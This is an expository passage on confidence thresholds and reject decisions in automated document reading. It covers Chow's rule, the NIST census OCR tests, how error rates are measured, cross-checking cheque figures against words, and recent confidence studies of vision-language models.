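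Some of the bad candidates come from pictures that contain no character. If every training picture is a digit, training never penalises a network for giving a confident answer to a smudge or half an 8. To prevent this, Bromley and Denker (1993) added such pictures to the training examples in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*. If a network has no rubbish class like the cheque reader's, the target for such a picture can be low at every output.

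Suppose training on rubbish had raised the penalty for reading the right half of the cheque's broken 8 as a 3 from 0.6 to 1.6. The total penalty for $136.40 would have risen from 1.8 to 2.8, and the machine would have chosen the correct amount, $86.40. But its confidence would have been only 0.48, so a keyer would still have had to look at the cheque.

The amount a network can reject is also limited, because one that learns to reject every half of a 4 will reject some genuine 1s too.

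### How many correct readings went to keyers

The 1992 NIST test of handprinted characters provides the clearest evidence of how well early systems ranked their own answers. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed the results on 58,646 separate digits. Most entrants had supplied a confidence score for each answer, so the researchers could reject the least certain answers first and calculate the error rate among the rest. They found that one formula fitted nearly all the systems for reject rates up to 15 percent:

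*e*(*R*) = [(*e*₀ − *e*ₘᵢₙ) × exp(−*R*/*R*₀) + *e*ₘᵢₙ] / (1 − *R*)

Here *R* is the reject rate, *e*(*R*) is the error rate among accepted digits and *e*₀ is the error rate with no rejects. The constant *e*ₘᵢₙ represents errors that rejection hardly reduces, and *R*₀ determines how quickly the benefit of rejecting more digits shrinks. For one of AT&T's systems, the fitted values were 0.0326 for *e*₀, 0.0018 for *e*ₘᵢₙ and 0.0509 for *R*₀. These values give the following results.

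| Digits rejected | Misreads as a share of accepted digits | Share of the latest 5% of rejects that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% | – |
| 5% | 1.4% | 39% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 15% | 0.4% | 5% |

Even among the first 5 percent of digits it rejected, the system had read most correctly. By the third step, keyers would have typed about 19 correctly read digits for every error they caught. Under Chow's rule, if a misread costs as much as 20 keyings, the system should keep rejecting digits as long as more than one in 20 of the next rejects is wrong. On this curve, that limit comes at a reject rate of about 13 percent.

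Geist and Wilkinson called this kind of rejection "inherently inefficient", because each error it removes makes the next one harder to find. They were surprised that systems with very different designs behaved so similarly, and could not determine whether the systems or the digits were the cause.

One exception shows why a low error rate is not enough. The entry listed as OCRSYS had the lowest error rate without rejects, about 1.6 percent, but its confidence scores were nearly useless. According to its fitted curve, rejecting 10 percent of the digits would have reduced the error rate among the rest only to 1.5 percent. The AT&T system made twice as many errors as OCRSYS without rejects, but fewer than half as many once each had rejected 10 percent of the digits.

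Another entry's developers deliberately gave an illegal character as the answer for 90 percent of the digits that their system rejected, so those answers were certain to count as wrong. This made the system look unusually good at detecting its own errors without making its accepted answers any more accurate.

Geist also read 10,000 of the digits. He marked 1.2 percent as ambiguous and misread 0.35 percent of the rest, less than a quarter of the best machine's error rate at the same reject rate. Much of the machines' difficulty therefore came from digits a person could read with confidence.

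### The banks' threshold of economic viability

The banks' minimum standard of 50 percent correct, 49 percent rejected and 1 percent misread allows one in 51 accepted amounts, or about 2 percent, to be wrong. It limits misreads but doesn't assign them a cost. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compare Chow's approach with two alternatives. A user can cap the error rate among accepted answers and then accept as many as possible, or set a minimum read rate and then make the error rate as low as possible. They prove that in all three cases the best strategy is to accept answers whose risk is below a cut-off and reject those above it. A bank that doesn't know how much a misread costs can therefore still rank answers by risk, as Chow's rule requires.

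The standard nevertheless implies a limit on what a misread may cost. Keying 100 cheques at $0.05 each costs $5.00. With a machine that just meets the standard, the bank pays $2.45 to key 49 cheques, plus the cost of one misread. Leaving aside the price of the machine and any mistakes by keyers, the bank saves money only if a misread costs less than $2.55, or 51 keyings. If a misread costs $5, using the machine is more expensive than keying every cheque. With the AT&T result on business cheques, 17 percent rejected and 1 percent misread, the limit rises to $4.15.

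The error rate among accepted cheques is also an average, which can hide some poor decisions. Suppose that 41 of the 51 accepted cheques each have a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong and the other ten each have an 8 percent chance. The expected total is still about one misread. But under Chow's rule, the machine should accept those ten only if a misread costs less than about $0.63. A bank whose misreads cost $1 should send them to keyers, even though the machine already meets the standard.

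A single rate for all cheques also leaves out the size of the sum. Reading $86.40 as $86 and reading it as $8,640 each count as one misread. Chow's 1957 approach could treat them differently because it allowed a separate weight for each kind of error. If the cost of a misread rises from $1 to $100, the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.9995. In the AT&T procedure, as LeCun and colleagues describe it, the system compares the confidence score with a given threshold, and the decision doesn't depend on the amount.

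A bank could instead have a person check every cheque that the machine reads as above a certain sum. That would catch $86.40 read as $8,640, but it would miss $8,640 read as $86.40, because the misread amount would fall below the limit. To guard against both errors, the system would have to take into account other likely amounts besides the one it chose. For example, it could multiply the probability of each alternative by the cost of that error, add up the results and send the cheque to a person if the total exceeded the cost of typing in the amount by hand.

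### Where the rule's assumptions fail

Chow's rule assumes that the user knows the costs. If a bank estimates the cost of a misread at $1 when it is really $5, it sets the threshold at 0.95 instead of 0.99. It then accepts answers with a 0.96 probability of being right. These misreads cost the bank an average of 20 cents per accepted answer, when keying would cost 5 cents. Franc and colleagues point out that the costs may not have the same units. A wrong entry in a vehicle register is hard to express in minutes of a keyer's time. Keying costs vary too. An extra reject costs little when keyers are waiting for work, but may cost much more when it delays a whole batch.

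The rule also works only if the scores match the true probabilities. Suppose that answers with a score of 0.95 are right only 90 percent of the time. A bank whose misreads cost $1 would accept these answers and lose an average of 10 cents on each, twice the cost of keying. If the scores are too high but still rank the answers correctly, the bank can fix this by comparing scores with correct readings and moving the threshold. Moving a single threshold cannot correct a wrong ranking.

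Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class, or one per digit in a digit reader. This would help if, for instance, the scores were too high for fives and too low for ones. They tested this on images of farmland, using a neural network and another classifier to sort pixels into five classes, such as potatoes and bare soil. At equal rejection rates of up to 20 percent, separate thresholds gave more accurate results than a single one.

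That test probably overstates the benefit. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels they used to measure the results, and five adjustable thresholds can fit the quirks of a data set more closely than one. Their theoretical result is only that the best set of separate thresholds can never do worse than a single one, since a user could set all five to the same value. It does not guarantee that a user will find a better set from limited data.

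Finally, the rule assumes that keyers always get the answer right. If they mistype a share *k* of the rejects, and their errors cost as much as the machine's, a reject costs *r* + *k* × *m*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *r*/*m* − *k*. When a misread costs $5, a 1 percent keying error rate lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.98, and the 3.4 percent error rate of the human judge in Martin and Pittman's test on digits lowers it to about 0.96. However expensive misreads become, the threshold should never exceed 1 − *k*, because above that the keyer is more likely to be wrong than the machine. Since *k* is the error rate on rejected documents, it is probably higher than the keyers' average.

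### Confidence scores in language and vision-language models

Companies that use a language model or a vision-language model to extract fields from documents must also decide when to hand a document to a person. These models assign a probability to each token, or fragment of text, that they produce, so the obvious confidence score is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of errors in reading text from images, compares this score with several alternatives, including asking the model to rate its answer from 1 to 5, generating several answers and measuring how far they agree, and telling the model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

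Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested three confidence scores on invoices read by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which got about 27 percent of the 267 test fields wrong. Kumar compared the scores by their *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average token probability had an AUC of 0.705, the model's rating of its own confidence 0.692, and agreement among five answers 0.744. With the threshold at 0.5, all three methods accepted nearly every answer, and about a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong.

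Kumar explains that token probabilities measure the model's confidence in the text it produces, while many errors come from the document. If another program has garbled a blurred invoice number, the model may copy the garbled version with high confidence. Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, built a classifier that also uses the sharpness of the image, the confidence of a separate OCR program and the agreement between two differently worded requests to the model. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.928. Its scores still differed from the actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, but a calibration step reduced the gap to about 3 points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

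In the classifier's highest confidence band, 99.1 percent of the values were right. Kumar's abstract does not give the size of this band. If the result comes from the 267 test fields, of which about 196 were right, 99.1 percent must mean one error among 106 to 117 accepted fields. The read rate would then be 40 to 44 percent, with about 0.4 percent of all fields misread. Both rates would be lower than the banks' old standard, but close to it. Because the misread rate would be based on a single error, the true rate could easily be several times higher.

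*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, which shows what can happen when the documents change. Google's Gemini 3 Flash extracted the values, and a smaller vision-language model marked where each one appeared on the page. A calibrator then estimated the probability that each value was right, using the smaller model's internal activity and other signals. The researchers, who work for the consulting company Quantiphi, trained the calibrator on invoices and other business documents, then also tested it on two unfamiliar kinds of form. The table gives the results for the version that used all the signals and left the smaller model unmodified.

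| Documents | Fields | Values correct | AUC | Average gap between score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 15,291 | 60% | 0.91 | 4 points |
| Notices of large shareholdings | 6,229 | 77% | 0.62 | 31 points |
| Registrations of foreign agents | 501 | 86% | 0.79 | 48 points |

Gemini read the unfamiliar forms more accurately, but the confidence scores became much less reliable. On the shareholding notices, the scores ranked right values above wrong ones only a little better than chance. On the foreign-agent forms, only 14 percent of the values were wrong, so the 48-point gap between confidence and accuracy must come mainly from scores that were too low. A company using those scores would pay people to check many correct values. Training the smaller model to find values on the page narrowed the gaps to 19 and 35 points, but did not improve the ranking on either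 kind of form.

Harikrishnan and colleagues also scored the locations that the smaller model marked. On the shareholding notices, the unmodified model marked the right place for only about 2 percent of the fields. The calibrator still achieved an AUC of 0.98 and an average gap of less than 1 point, mostly by giving nearly every location a low score. The system would have accepted just 1 percent of the fields, which shows why a confidence method's results should be reported with its read rate.

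The researchers call a threshold of 0.80 strict, but by Chow's rule it suits a task in which a misread costs only five times as much as a check by a person. The bank with $5 misreads needed 0.99. The researchers found that correct labels for about 120 fields from a new kind of document restored much of the ranking of locations, raising the AUC from 0.641 to 0.905 on one kind of form and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other. This is the same remedy as Denker and LeCun's calibration set, with examples from the documents that the system will read. But 120 fields are too few to confirm that a threshold of 0.99 works, because even if the system accepted all of them, a 1 percent error rate would produce only about one misread.

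## How error rates were measured

To measure how often a reader is wrong, engineers use a *truthed test set*, a collection of document images whose correct readings people have established. *Methods for Evaluating the Performance of Systems Intended to Recognize Characters* (Garris, 1993) describes how NIST used such sets. The reader processes the images, and a scoring program compares its answers with the correct ones. Testers don't need to know how a reader works, so they can use one set to compare products whose makers keep their methods secret.

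The comparison sorts the answers into four groups: accepted and right, accepted and wrong, rejected but right, and rejected and wrong. It therefore shows unnecessary rejects as well as misreads.

The tester's choice of scoring rules can also change the result. Garris explains that when a reader can't identify a form's type and rejects the whole page, the tester may count every character on that page as missed, or may score characters only on forms that the reader accepted and identified correctly. The two rules give different character error rates for the same run.

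Truthing, or recording the correct label for each character, takes a lot of labour. NIST's system read 273,000 handprinted digits on 2,100 forms in about four hours, but a technician needed six months to check the output by eye. Once people have truthed a set of characters, a program can score any number of runs against it.

### Mistakes in the correct answers

The people who label test digits make mistakes too. When AT&T tested its 1989 digit network, Le Cun and colleagues blamed about a quarter of the errors on wrong labels. When it had to classify every digit, the network got 3.4 percent of 2,707 test digits wrong, or about 92, all of them among the 2,007 handwritten ones. If a quarter of those errors came from wrong labels, more than 1 percent of the handwritten digits were mislabelled. Raising the confidence threshold for accepting a digit does little to remove such errors, because a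 network can be confident and right about a clear digit that someone has mislabelled. Wrong labels can therefore account for a growing share of the apparent misreads as the network improves.

One remedy is to have several people read each item. *The Second Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference* (Geist, Wilkinson and colleagues, 1994) reports that, for a 1994 test on census forms, two people separately typed in each answer and a third settled the differences. This catches most slips but misses any mistake that both typists make.

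The same test also included microfilm images, which the organisers scored against the answers that keyers had typed in during the 1990 census. The double keying of the paper forms showed that those keyers had got 8.5 percent of the answers wrong. If they did equally badly on the microfilmed forms, even a perfect reader would have appeared to get about 8.5 percent wrong. The best system's error rate was 39.7 percent on paper and 50.0 percent on microfilm. The poor quality of the microfilm images probably explains much of the difference, but wrong reference answers must explain some of it.

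Leaving out disputed items makes the reference answers more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than daily use, where a document reader cannot skip such items. For NIST's 1992 test of single characters, the organisers kept a problematic character only if the last two people to look at it agreed.

According to Lawson and colleagues, postal researchers tried to save time by having the address reader propose answers for a person to check and correct. But a tired checker may approve a plausible wrong answer, and the test would then count a misread as correct.

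### From digits to whole fields

The 1989 network reached a 1 percent error rate on handwritten digits when it rejected about 9 percent of them. The machine can use a ZIP code only if it accepts all five digits. If digits are independent, the chance of that is 0.91⁵, or about 62 percent. The chance that an accepted code contains at least one wrong digit is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent. Le Cun and colleagues don't specify whether their 1 percent is a share of accepted digits or of all digits, but the result is about 5 percent either way. Out of 1,000 codes, the machine would accept about 624, misread about 31 of those and leave 376 to keyers.

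However, rejects and errors on the digits of a single code are probably not independent. One person writes all five digits with the same pen, and a misplaced cut between two digits damages both. Le Cun and colleagues attributed about half of the network's errors to faulty cutting. If rejects and errors cluster on the same envelopes, the machine accepts more codes and gets a smaller share of them wrong than independence would predict. In the extreme case, where all the bad digits fall in the same few codes, it would accept 91 percent of the codes and get only 1 percent of those wrong.

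Some evidence that errors cluster by writer comes from Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992), in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*. They divided digits written by 500 high-school students into ten groups of 50 writers and measured a NIST classifier's error rate on each group. The average was 3.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between groups. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would have been about 0.25 points. In three similar comparisons, the spread was 1.2 to 1.7 times what independent errors would produce. Ten groups give only a rough estimate, but some people's digits seem consistently harder to read than others'.

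The 9 percent figure is also a best case, because the AT&T group tuned its three limits for accepting a digit on the test digits themselves. The limits applied to the highest output, the second-highest output and the gap between them. The same limits would probably have produced an error rate above 1 percent on new digits.

For text, a field error rate can make a useful answer look as bad as a useless one. Geist and colleagues give the example of two census answers, DRIVES TRUCKS and WAITS ON TABLES. One reader returns DRIVES TRUCK and WAITS TABLES, and another returns DROP FORGING and WRITES TABLOIDS. Both have a field error rate of 100 percent. The researchers therefore also calculated a *field distance rate*:

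wrong characters / (right characters + wrong characters)

Wrong characters include missing, extra and substituted ones. The first reader got 4 characters wrong and 24 right, an error rate of 14 percent, and the second got 18 wrong and 12 right, an error rate of 60 percent. A clerk could still assign the right occupation code to the first reader's answers. This measure would be misleading for a cheque, where one wrong digit can change the amount by thousands of dollars.

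Error rates rise again from fields to documents. If each field on a 30-field form has an independent 1 percent chance of being misread, about 26 percent of forms will contain at least one error.

### The 1992 test of single characters

After the 1990 census, the Census Bureau and NIST organised two tests to find out whether machines could take over some of the keying. The first was the 1992 test whose digit results Geist and Wilkinson analysed. It also included 12,000 capitals and 12,000 small letters. Each entrant received a disc of more than 300,000 characters it could train on, then a test disc without the answers. Twenty-nine organisations agreed to take part, and 26 returned results from more than 45 systems. The most common design used a neural network to classify characters by features that people had chosen. The entrants ran the test unsupervised, and the organisers warned buyers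 not to base a purchase on the results.

Afterwards a technician read the same characters one at a time. He first went through them fairly quickly and could skip any he didn't recognise at once. He then went back to those and took as long as he wanted. The table gives error rates without rejects. On the quick pass through the digits, most of his errors were characters he had skipped.

| Characters | Best system | Level that about half of the systems beat | Technician, quick pass | Technician, after second look |
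|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.6% | 5% | 3.6% | 1% at most |
| Capitals | 3.7% | 10% | 8.5% | 3.8% |
| Small letters | 12.7% | 20% | 13.9% | 8.6% |

The best machine matched the technician on capitals, but he did better on digits and small letters. Geist and colleagues concluded that people no longer had an economically significant advantage over machines at this task, because they did better only on the slow second pass. A machine could do the first pass and leave the least certain characters to a person. This conclusion applies only to characters without context, since a person reading a word can use its other letters to identify a doubtful one.

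### The 1994 test of whole answers

The second test used handwritten answers from the long form of the 1990 census. People had described their employer's business, their kind of work and their main duties, each in a box without separate spaces for letters. The paper and microfilm parts of the test each had 9,000 such answers on 3,000 images. Entrants had to read them within two weeks for their results to count as on time. Twenty-five organisations agreed to take part, but only ten submitted results, and the first training disc of microfilm images had discouraged some of the others. The results therefore probably make the state of the art look better than it was.

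The table gives errors on paper forms as a share of accepted fields, for four of the systems submitted on time. ERIM is the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan, CGK was a German company and IDIAP is a Swiss research institute. The Buffalo entry came from the university centre that also worked on address reading.

| Reader | No rejects | 40% rejected | 50% rejected | 60% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
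| ERIM | 39.7% | 12.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| CGK | 50.5% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| IDIAP | 52.6% | 25.8% | 16.8% | 10.7% |
| Buffalo | 58.7% | 41.5% | 38.7% | 37.6% |
| Census keyers in 1990 | 8.5% | – | – | – |

Machines that could nearly match people on single characters were far behind them on phrases. ERIM's system had to reject more than 45 percent of the fields before its error rate fell to that of the human keyers. When it rejected 50 percent, it misread about 3 percent of all fields.

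Geist and colleagues then simulated splitting the work, using ERIM's answers for the 40 percent of fields with the highest confidence scores and the 1990 keyers' answers for the rest. The combination got 8.34 percent of the fields wrong, compared with 8.58 percent for the keyers alone. The keyers made 116 errors that the combination avoided, but the combination made 96 that the keyers had avoided, and a difference of 20 fields could easily be due to chance. In this simulation, the machine could have taken over 40 percent of the typing without noticeably changing accuracy.

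The same figures show that the rejected fields were much harder for people. ERIM's 3.6 percent error rate on 40 percent of the fields contributes 1.4 percentage points to the combined error rate of 8.34 percent. The keyers' errors on the remaining 60 percent account for the other 6.9 points, so they got about 11.5 percent of those fields wrong. On the fields that the machine accepted, the keyers' error rate was about 4 percent.

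The main new difficulty was separating the letters. The more accurate systems deliberately made more cuts than needed, as AT&T's cheque reader did. Wilson and colleagues found that, among the many organisations that entered both tests, error rates on single characters in 1992 did not correlate with error rates on fields in 1994. A buyer would therefore have learned little from a reader's digit score about how well it read answers.

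Error rates also depended on the systems' dictionaries of expected words and phrases. When CGK typed in all the test answers and added the missing ones to its dictionaries, its error rate without rejects fell from 50.5 to 38.1 percent. NIST then ran CGK's output through a NIST correction program, using dictionaries that held only the phrases in the test. The error rate fell to 21.0 percent, although recognition of the characters themselves had not improved. The organisers kept these results out of the main comparison because no census office could know the answers beforehand.

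A larger dictionary did not always reduce errors. IDIAP compared a dictionary of 150,000 phrases, which covered 87 percent of the test answers, with one of 20,000, which covered about 66 percent. The smaller one gave fewer errors. The larger dictionary's extra phrases included about 20 useless ones for every useful one, and the machine could confuse the right answer with a useless phrase.

### What a small test can prove

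The number of misreads in a test varies by chance from one sample to the next. For the six or so misreads among AT&T's 646 business cheques, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.3 to 2 percent. A bank with a million such cheques could therefore expect between about 3,000 and 20,000 wrong amounts. Even a test with no misreads leaves the true rate uncertain, because a reader with a true rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 documents without a misread.

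It takes many more cheques to distinguish a reader that misreads 1 percent from one that misreads 0.5 percent. If each reads a separate sample, the usual formula for the size of each sample is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two misread rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, *n* is about 4,700 cheques per reader, more than seven times AT&T's sample. Fewer are enough if both readers process the same cheques and tend to misread the same ones. To show that a single reader with a true rate of 0.5 percent beats a fixed limit of 1 percent, a bank would need about 2,600.

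These numbers hold only if errors are independent. If errors cluster by writer as much as they appear to in the students' digits, the sample has to be about 1.4 to 4 times as large. Errors on business cheques may cluster by company, because a locator that picks the wrong number on one of a company's cheques will probably do so on all of them. A thousand cheques from ten companies are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand from 500 companies.

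As document readers improved, measuring their error rates required larger tests. By 1996, Wilson and colleagues considered machine-printed characters so easy to read that only tests on 10,000 to 1,000,000 of them could still yield useful information.

### Laboratory digits and working documents

A large sample does not help if it comes from the wrong documents. In the 1992 test, Census Bureau field workers had written the characters on the training disc, but high-school students had written the test characters. Wilkinson and colleagues measured the effect of this difference with a simple classifier. When they trained it on the workers' digits, it misread 1.7 percent of other workers' digits and 6.8 percent of the students'. When they trained it on the students' digits, it misread 3.5 percent of the workers' digits and 3.8 percent of the students'.

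Handwriting may not be the only reason. The program that separated the workers' characters had failed more often than the newer one used for the students' characters, so the workers' set probably lacked many awkward digits. But at least one difference in handwriting mattered. Barred sevens, like the one on Turk's postal test letter, were much more common among the students. When Kodak added such sevens to its training examples, its error rate on all digits fell from 4.7 to 4.1 percent.

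Some documents can also be harder to read, even for a reader trained on them. In 2009, Kermorvant, Bianne and colleagues at A2iA, the company behind the French cheque reader, argued in *From isolated handwritten characters to fields recognition* that research on two popular sets of digits, USPS and MNIST, gave a misleading picture of industrial work. They compared MNIST, on which AT&T had tested LeNet-5, with digits from Italian tax forms. The forms were often badly scanned or faxed, and parts of the printed boxes remained in the pictures. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on each set and tested them on 10,000 other digits from the same source.

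| Classifier | MNIST, 60,000 training digits | Tax forms, 60,000 training digits | Tax forms, 240,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, similar to LeNet-5 | 0.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% | 9.7% | 5.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour method, which looks for similar training digits | 0.9% | 11.6% | Not tested |

The network and the nearest-neighbour method were practically equal on MNIST, but on the tax forms the nearest-neighbour method made five times as many errors. A buyer could not have predicted this from MNIST scores. The network lost much less accuracy, and training it on four times as many digits brought it most of the way back to its MNIST result. Laboratory rankings therefore did not transfer in this experiment, but the results do not show that neural networks were unfit for noisy forms.

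Kermorvant and colleagues also tested their network on a whole field, the 16-character tax code. It misread 5.4 percent of individual characters. If those errors had been independent and nothing had corrected them, about 59 percent of the codes would have contained at least one. Before the researchers used the code's check character, the actual rate was 31.4 percent. The program took into account which positions held letters and which held digits, which must have prevented some errors. The clustering of errors in the same codes probably accounts for some of the remaining difference.

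With the check character and a strict threshold, the researchers report a read rate of 65 percent, with only 0.01 percent of accepted codes wrong. The collection had 36,337 forms, and the article does not give the number set aside for this test. Even if the researchers used them all, 0.01 percent of the accepted codes would be about two errors. The misread rate was clearly very low, but two errors are too few to estimate it to within a factor of three.

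### Measuring errors in daily use

In daily use, each reject goes to a human keyer, but the computer accepts misreads as correct. Some misreads come to light later, when a customer complains or two records disagree, but counting only those leaves out the errors nobody noticed. To measure the error rate, someone has to reread a random sample of accepted documents. The Census Bureau checked its human keyers in a similar way in 1990, verifying 8 percent of their work on the long forms.

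Such sampling measures the average error rate reliably but is slow to reveal a change. Suppose a bank rechecks 200 accepted cheques a day and the machine has misread 1 percent of them. The bank will find about two misreads a day, or about 40 in 20 working days, which puts the true rate between about 0.7 and 1.4 percent. If a new cheque design suddenly doubles the rate, the checkers will find about four misreads that day, which could just as well be chance.

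The Postal Service wanted a fixed set of images on which to compare successive versions of its address reader. Lawson and colleagues describe a proposal for one million recent images of handwritten mail from at least 120 of the 251 sites that used the machine. Half would come from 20 selected sites, with 25,000 images each, and half from 100 other sites. Because it was so expensive to have people establish the correct answers, they would do so for only 100,000 images, chosen at random, 50,000 from each half. The read rate would be measured on the full set and the misread rate on the smaller one. The plan also mixed in at least 250,000 machine-printed addresses, because the system had to separate them from the handwritten ones.

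A sample of 100,000 images is large enough to estimate the national error rate precisely. If the machine misread 1 percent of them, the margin of error would be only about 0.06 points, assuming independent errors. But the sample would be of little use for judging most individual sites. Each of the 100 other sites would have about 500 truthed images and about five misreads, too few to tell a site with a serious problem from an average one. The 20 selected sites would have about 2,500 truthed images each, together making up half of the sample, so the Postal Service would have to weight the results by each site's mail volume to get a true national rate.

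The correct answer for an envelope can also change after someone has determined it, because the Postal Service adds addresses, moves them between ZIP codes and reassigns post-office box numbers. Lawson and colleagues therefore insisted that the machine and the people determining the correct answers from the images use address databases of the same date. Otherwise, the test could count a barcode as a misread even though it would have sent the letter to the right address.

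## Checking one reading against another

A confidence score compares different readings of the same ink, so it gives little protection when the program has picked the wrong ink, such as the cheque number instead of the amount on the example cheque for $86.40. But the writer of that cheque also wrote "eighty-six and 40/100" in words, and a system that reads both amounts will find that they differ. Other documents repeat information too. A deposit slip gives the total of several cheques, and a census form gives the number of people in a household as well as listing them.

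### Two readings that err independently

Suppose the system accepts a cheque only if its readings of the figures and the words agree. Let *a* be the probability that it misreads the figures and *b* the probability that it misreads the words. If the errors are independent, both readings are wrong with probability *a* × *b*. Even then, the error gets through only if both readings give the same wrong amount. If that happens in a share *s* of the double errors, the misread rate is

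*a* × *b* × *s*

Suppose each reading is independently wrong on 1 percent of a million cheques, and when both are wrong, they give the same amount one time in ten. Reading the figures alone would give 10,000 wrong amounts. Both readings would be wrong on 100 cheques, so comparing them would let only ten wrong amounts through. Staff would have to inspect the roughly 19,900 cheques on which the two amounts differ, and the machine would have read the figures correctly on about half of those.

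A shared cause of error can undo much of this gain. Suppose the scanner produces bad images of 2 percent of the cheques, and each reading is wrong on a quarter of those but on only about 0.5 percent of the others. Each reading still has an overall error rate of 1 percent, but both are now wrong on about 1,275 cheques instead of 100. If the two readings again give the same wrong amount on one in ten of these, about 128 wrong amounts get through.

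More errors go undetected when the shared cause leads both readings to the same wrong value. If it accounts for 5 percent of the 10,000 misreads, the comparison misses about 500 of them and reduces errors by a factor of 20 instead of 1,000.

The writer can also cause the same error in both amounts. Someone who means to pay $86.40 may write $68.40 in figures and then copy the mistake into words. The machine reads both correctly, the readings agree, and the bank pays the wrong sum. If the writer makes the mistake in only one place, the readings disagree even though the machine has read both correctly.

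### Figures against words

Kaufmann and Bunke, in *A System for the Automated Reading of Check Amounts*, tested the comparison of figures with words on 1,500 amounts from Swiss postal cheques. Their system read the figures correctly on 79.3 percent of the cheques and the words on 71.9 percent. It accepted the 58.1 percent on which the two readings agreed, with an error rate of 0.2 percent.

| 1,500 Swiss cheques | Words right | Words wrong |
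|---|---|---|
| Figures right | 869 | 320 |
| Figures wrong | 210 | 101 |

If the errors had been independent, both readings would have been right on about 855 cheques and both wrong on about 87. The actual counts are close to this, and the difference may be due to chance. Of the roughly 100 cheques that both readings got wrong, only two or three produced matching amounts. Kaufmann and Bunke had expected few matches, because a machine typically confuses different numbers when reading digits than when reading words. For example, a 1 can look like a 7, but "one" does not look much like "seven".

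Comparing the amount read from the figures with the amount read from the words removed about 99 percent of the errors in reading the figures, but it rejected 628 cheques. The figures had been read correctly on about half of these, the words on a third, and neither on the rest. Always accepting the same one of the two readings would have let through hundreds of wrong amounts.

These results are probably better than a bank would have obtained. People had cut the amounts out of the images by hand and removed any cents and currency signs, so the system could not pick the wrong zone or misplace the decimal point. The word reader also used hidden Markov models, so the test shows what comparing readings can add but doesn't isolate the errors of neural networks.

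To reduce rejects, Kaufmann and Bunke used a second classifier to reread single words that did not match the corresponding digit. They applied it to 251 of the 628 cheques, and the system then accepted 108 of these, raising the read rate to 65.4 percent without adding an error. But 108 cheques is a small sample, so the true error rate on such cheques could still be as high as about 3 percent. A second reading might also change a correct word to match a misread digit, so they left out cheques on which the digit had a low confidence score.

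A looser rule accepted the figures if they matched either of the two best readings of the words. Its read rate was nearly the same, 65.6 percent, but its error rate was 0.4 percent. The difference in errors is about three cheques.

Other groups also found that the words were useful even though machines read them poorly. Parascript (1999), a software company, described a reader for American personal cheques that recognised digits by matching their shapes with stored prototypes. The reader was right on 85 percent of cheques when it had to answer for every one, and it could read 67 percent with a 1 percent error rate. A system for French cheques did much better, recognising about 75 percent with roughly one error in 10,000. Its test set had about 170,000 cheques, so that rate is based on about 17 errors.

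Reading the words first can also make the figures easier to read. *Bankcheck recognition using cross validation between legal and courtesy amounts* (1997) describes a system, developed partly at the University at Buffalo, that listed possible amounts from the words and then looked for the best match in the figures. It read 43.8 percent of cheques with no errors. But the two readings were not independent, because the system could only read the figures as an amount already on the list, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than in the Swiss system.

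Most false alarms come from misreading the amount in words. Suppose a system accepts 10,000 cheques on the figures alone and misreads 1 percent of them. A word reader as unreliable as the Swiss one, with independent errors, would disagree with about 2,780 correct readings and expose nearly all of the 100 misreads. At 5 cents each, typing in these 2,880 amounts costs $144, or about $1.44 for each misread caught. The check is worthwhile for the bank that loses $5 per misread, but not for the one that loses $1. The second bank could still benefit by using only word readings with high confidence scores.

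Some disagreements that look like false alarms reveal problems with the cheque. According to CRN's *A2iA's Software Is Checking It Twice*, version 3.2 of A2iA's cheque reader looked for mismatches between figures and words partly to find cheques filled in wrongly or altered fraudulently. The company's announcement in ATM Marketplace's *A2iA adds features to ATM check reader software* (2008) describes the reader's "proprietary advanced neural network", so at least part of the engine was neural by then. The current documentation, Tungsten Automation's *A2iA CheckReader*, specifies that the software processes the figures and words independently.

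That separation disappears when one vision-language model reads both amounts from the same image. *CARLAR Influence* (Choi, Paul and Singh, 2026) tested two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 243 cheques. The figures and words gave different amounts on 124 of them. On the other 119, one amount had no label in the data set, and the researchers treated it as zero. With the figures blacked out and the words visible, GPT-4.1 still returned two equal amounts on 73.7 percent of the cheques and Claude on 49.0 percent. A system that looked only for mismatches would have accepted all of these cheques.

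Blacking out the figures is an extreme test, and Choi and colleagues point out that equal answers do not prove that the model copied one amount from the other. But the models could report high confidence in such answers, so a confidence threshold would not reliably catch them. Adding an image of worked examples to the request increased the share of cheques on which Claude got both amounts right by up to 11.5 percentage points. It also led Claude to give equal answers less often, but GPT-4.1 gave them more often.

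### Balancing a deposit

Banks had long checked that the cheques in a deposit added up to the total on the deposit slip, less any cash. In a patent from the late 1980s, *Courtesy amount read and transaction balancing system*, Elischer, Keret and colleagues adapted this check to machine reading. Their reader identified each digit from its measured features using a decision tree rather than a neural network, but the balancing procedure would work with any reader that supplies a confidence score.

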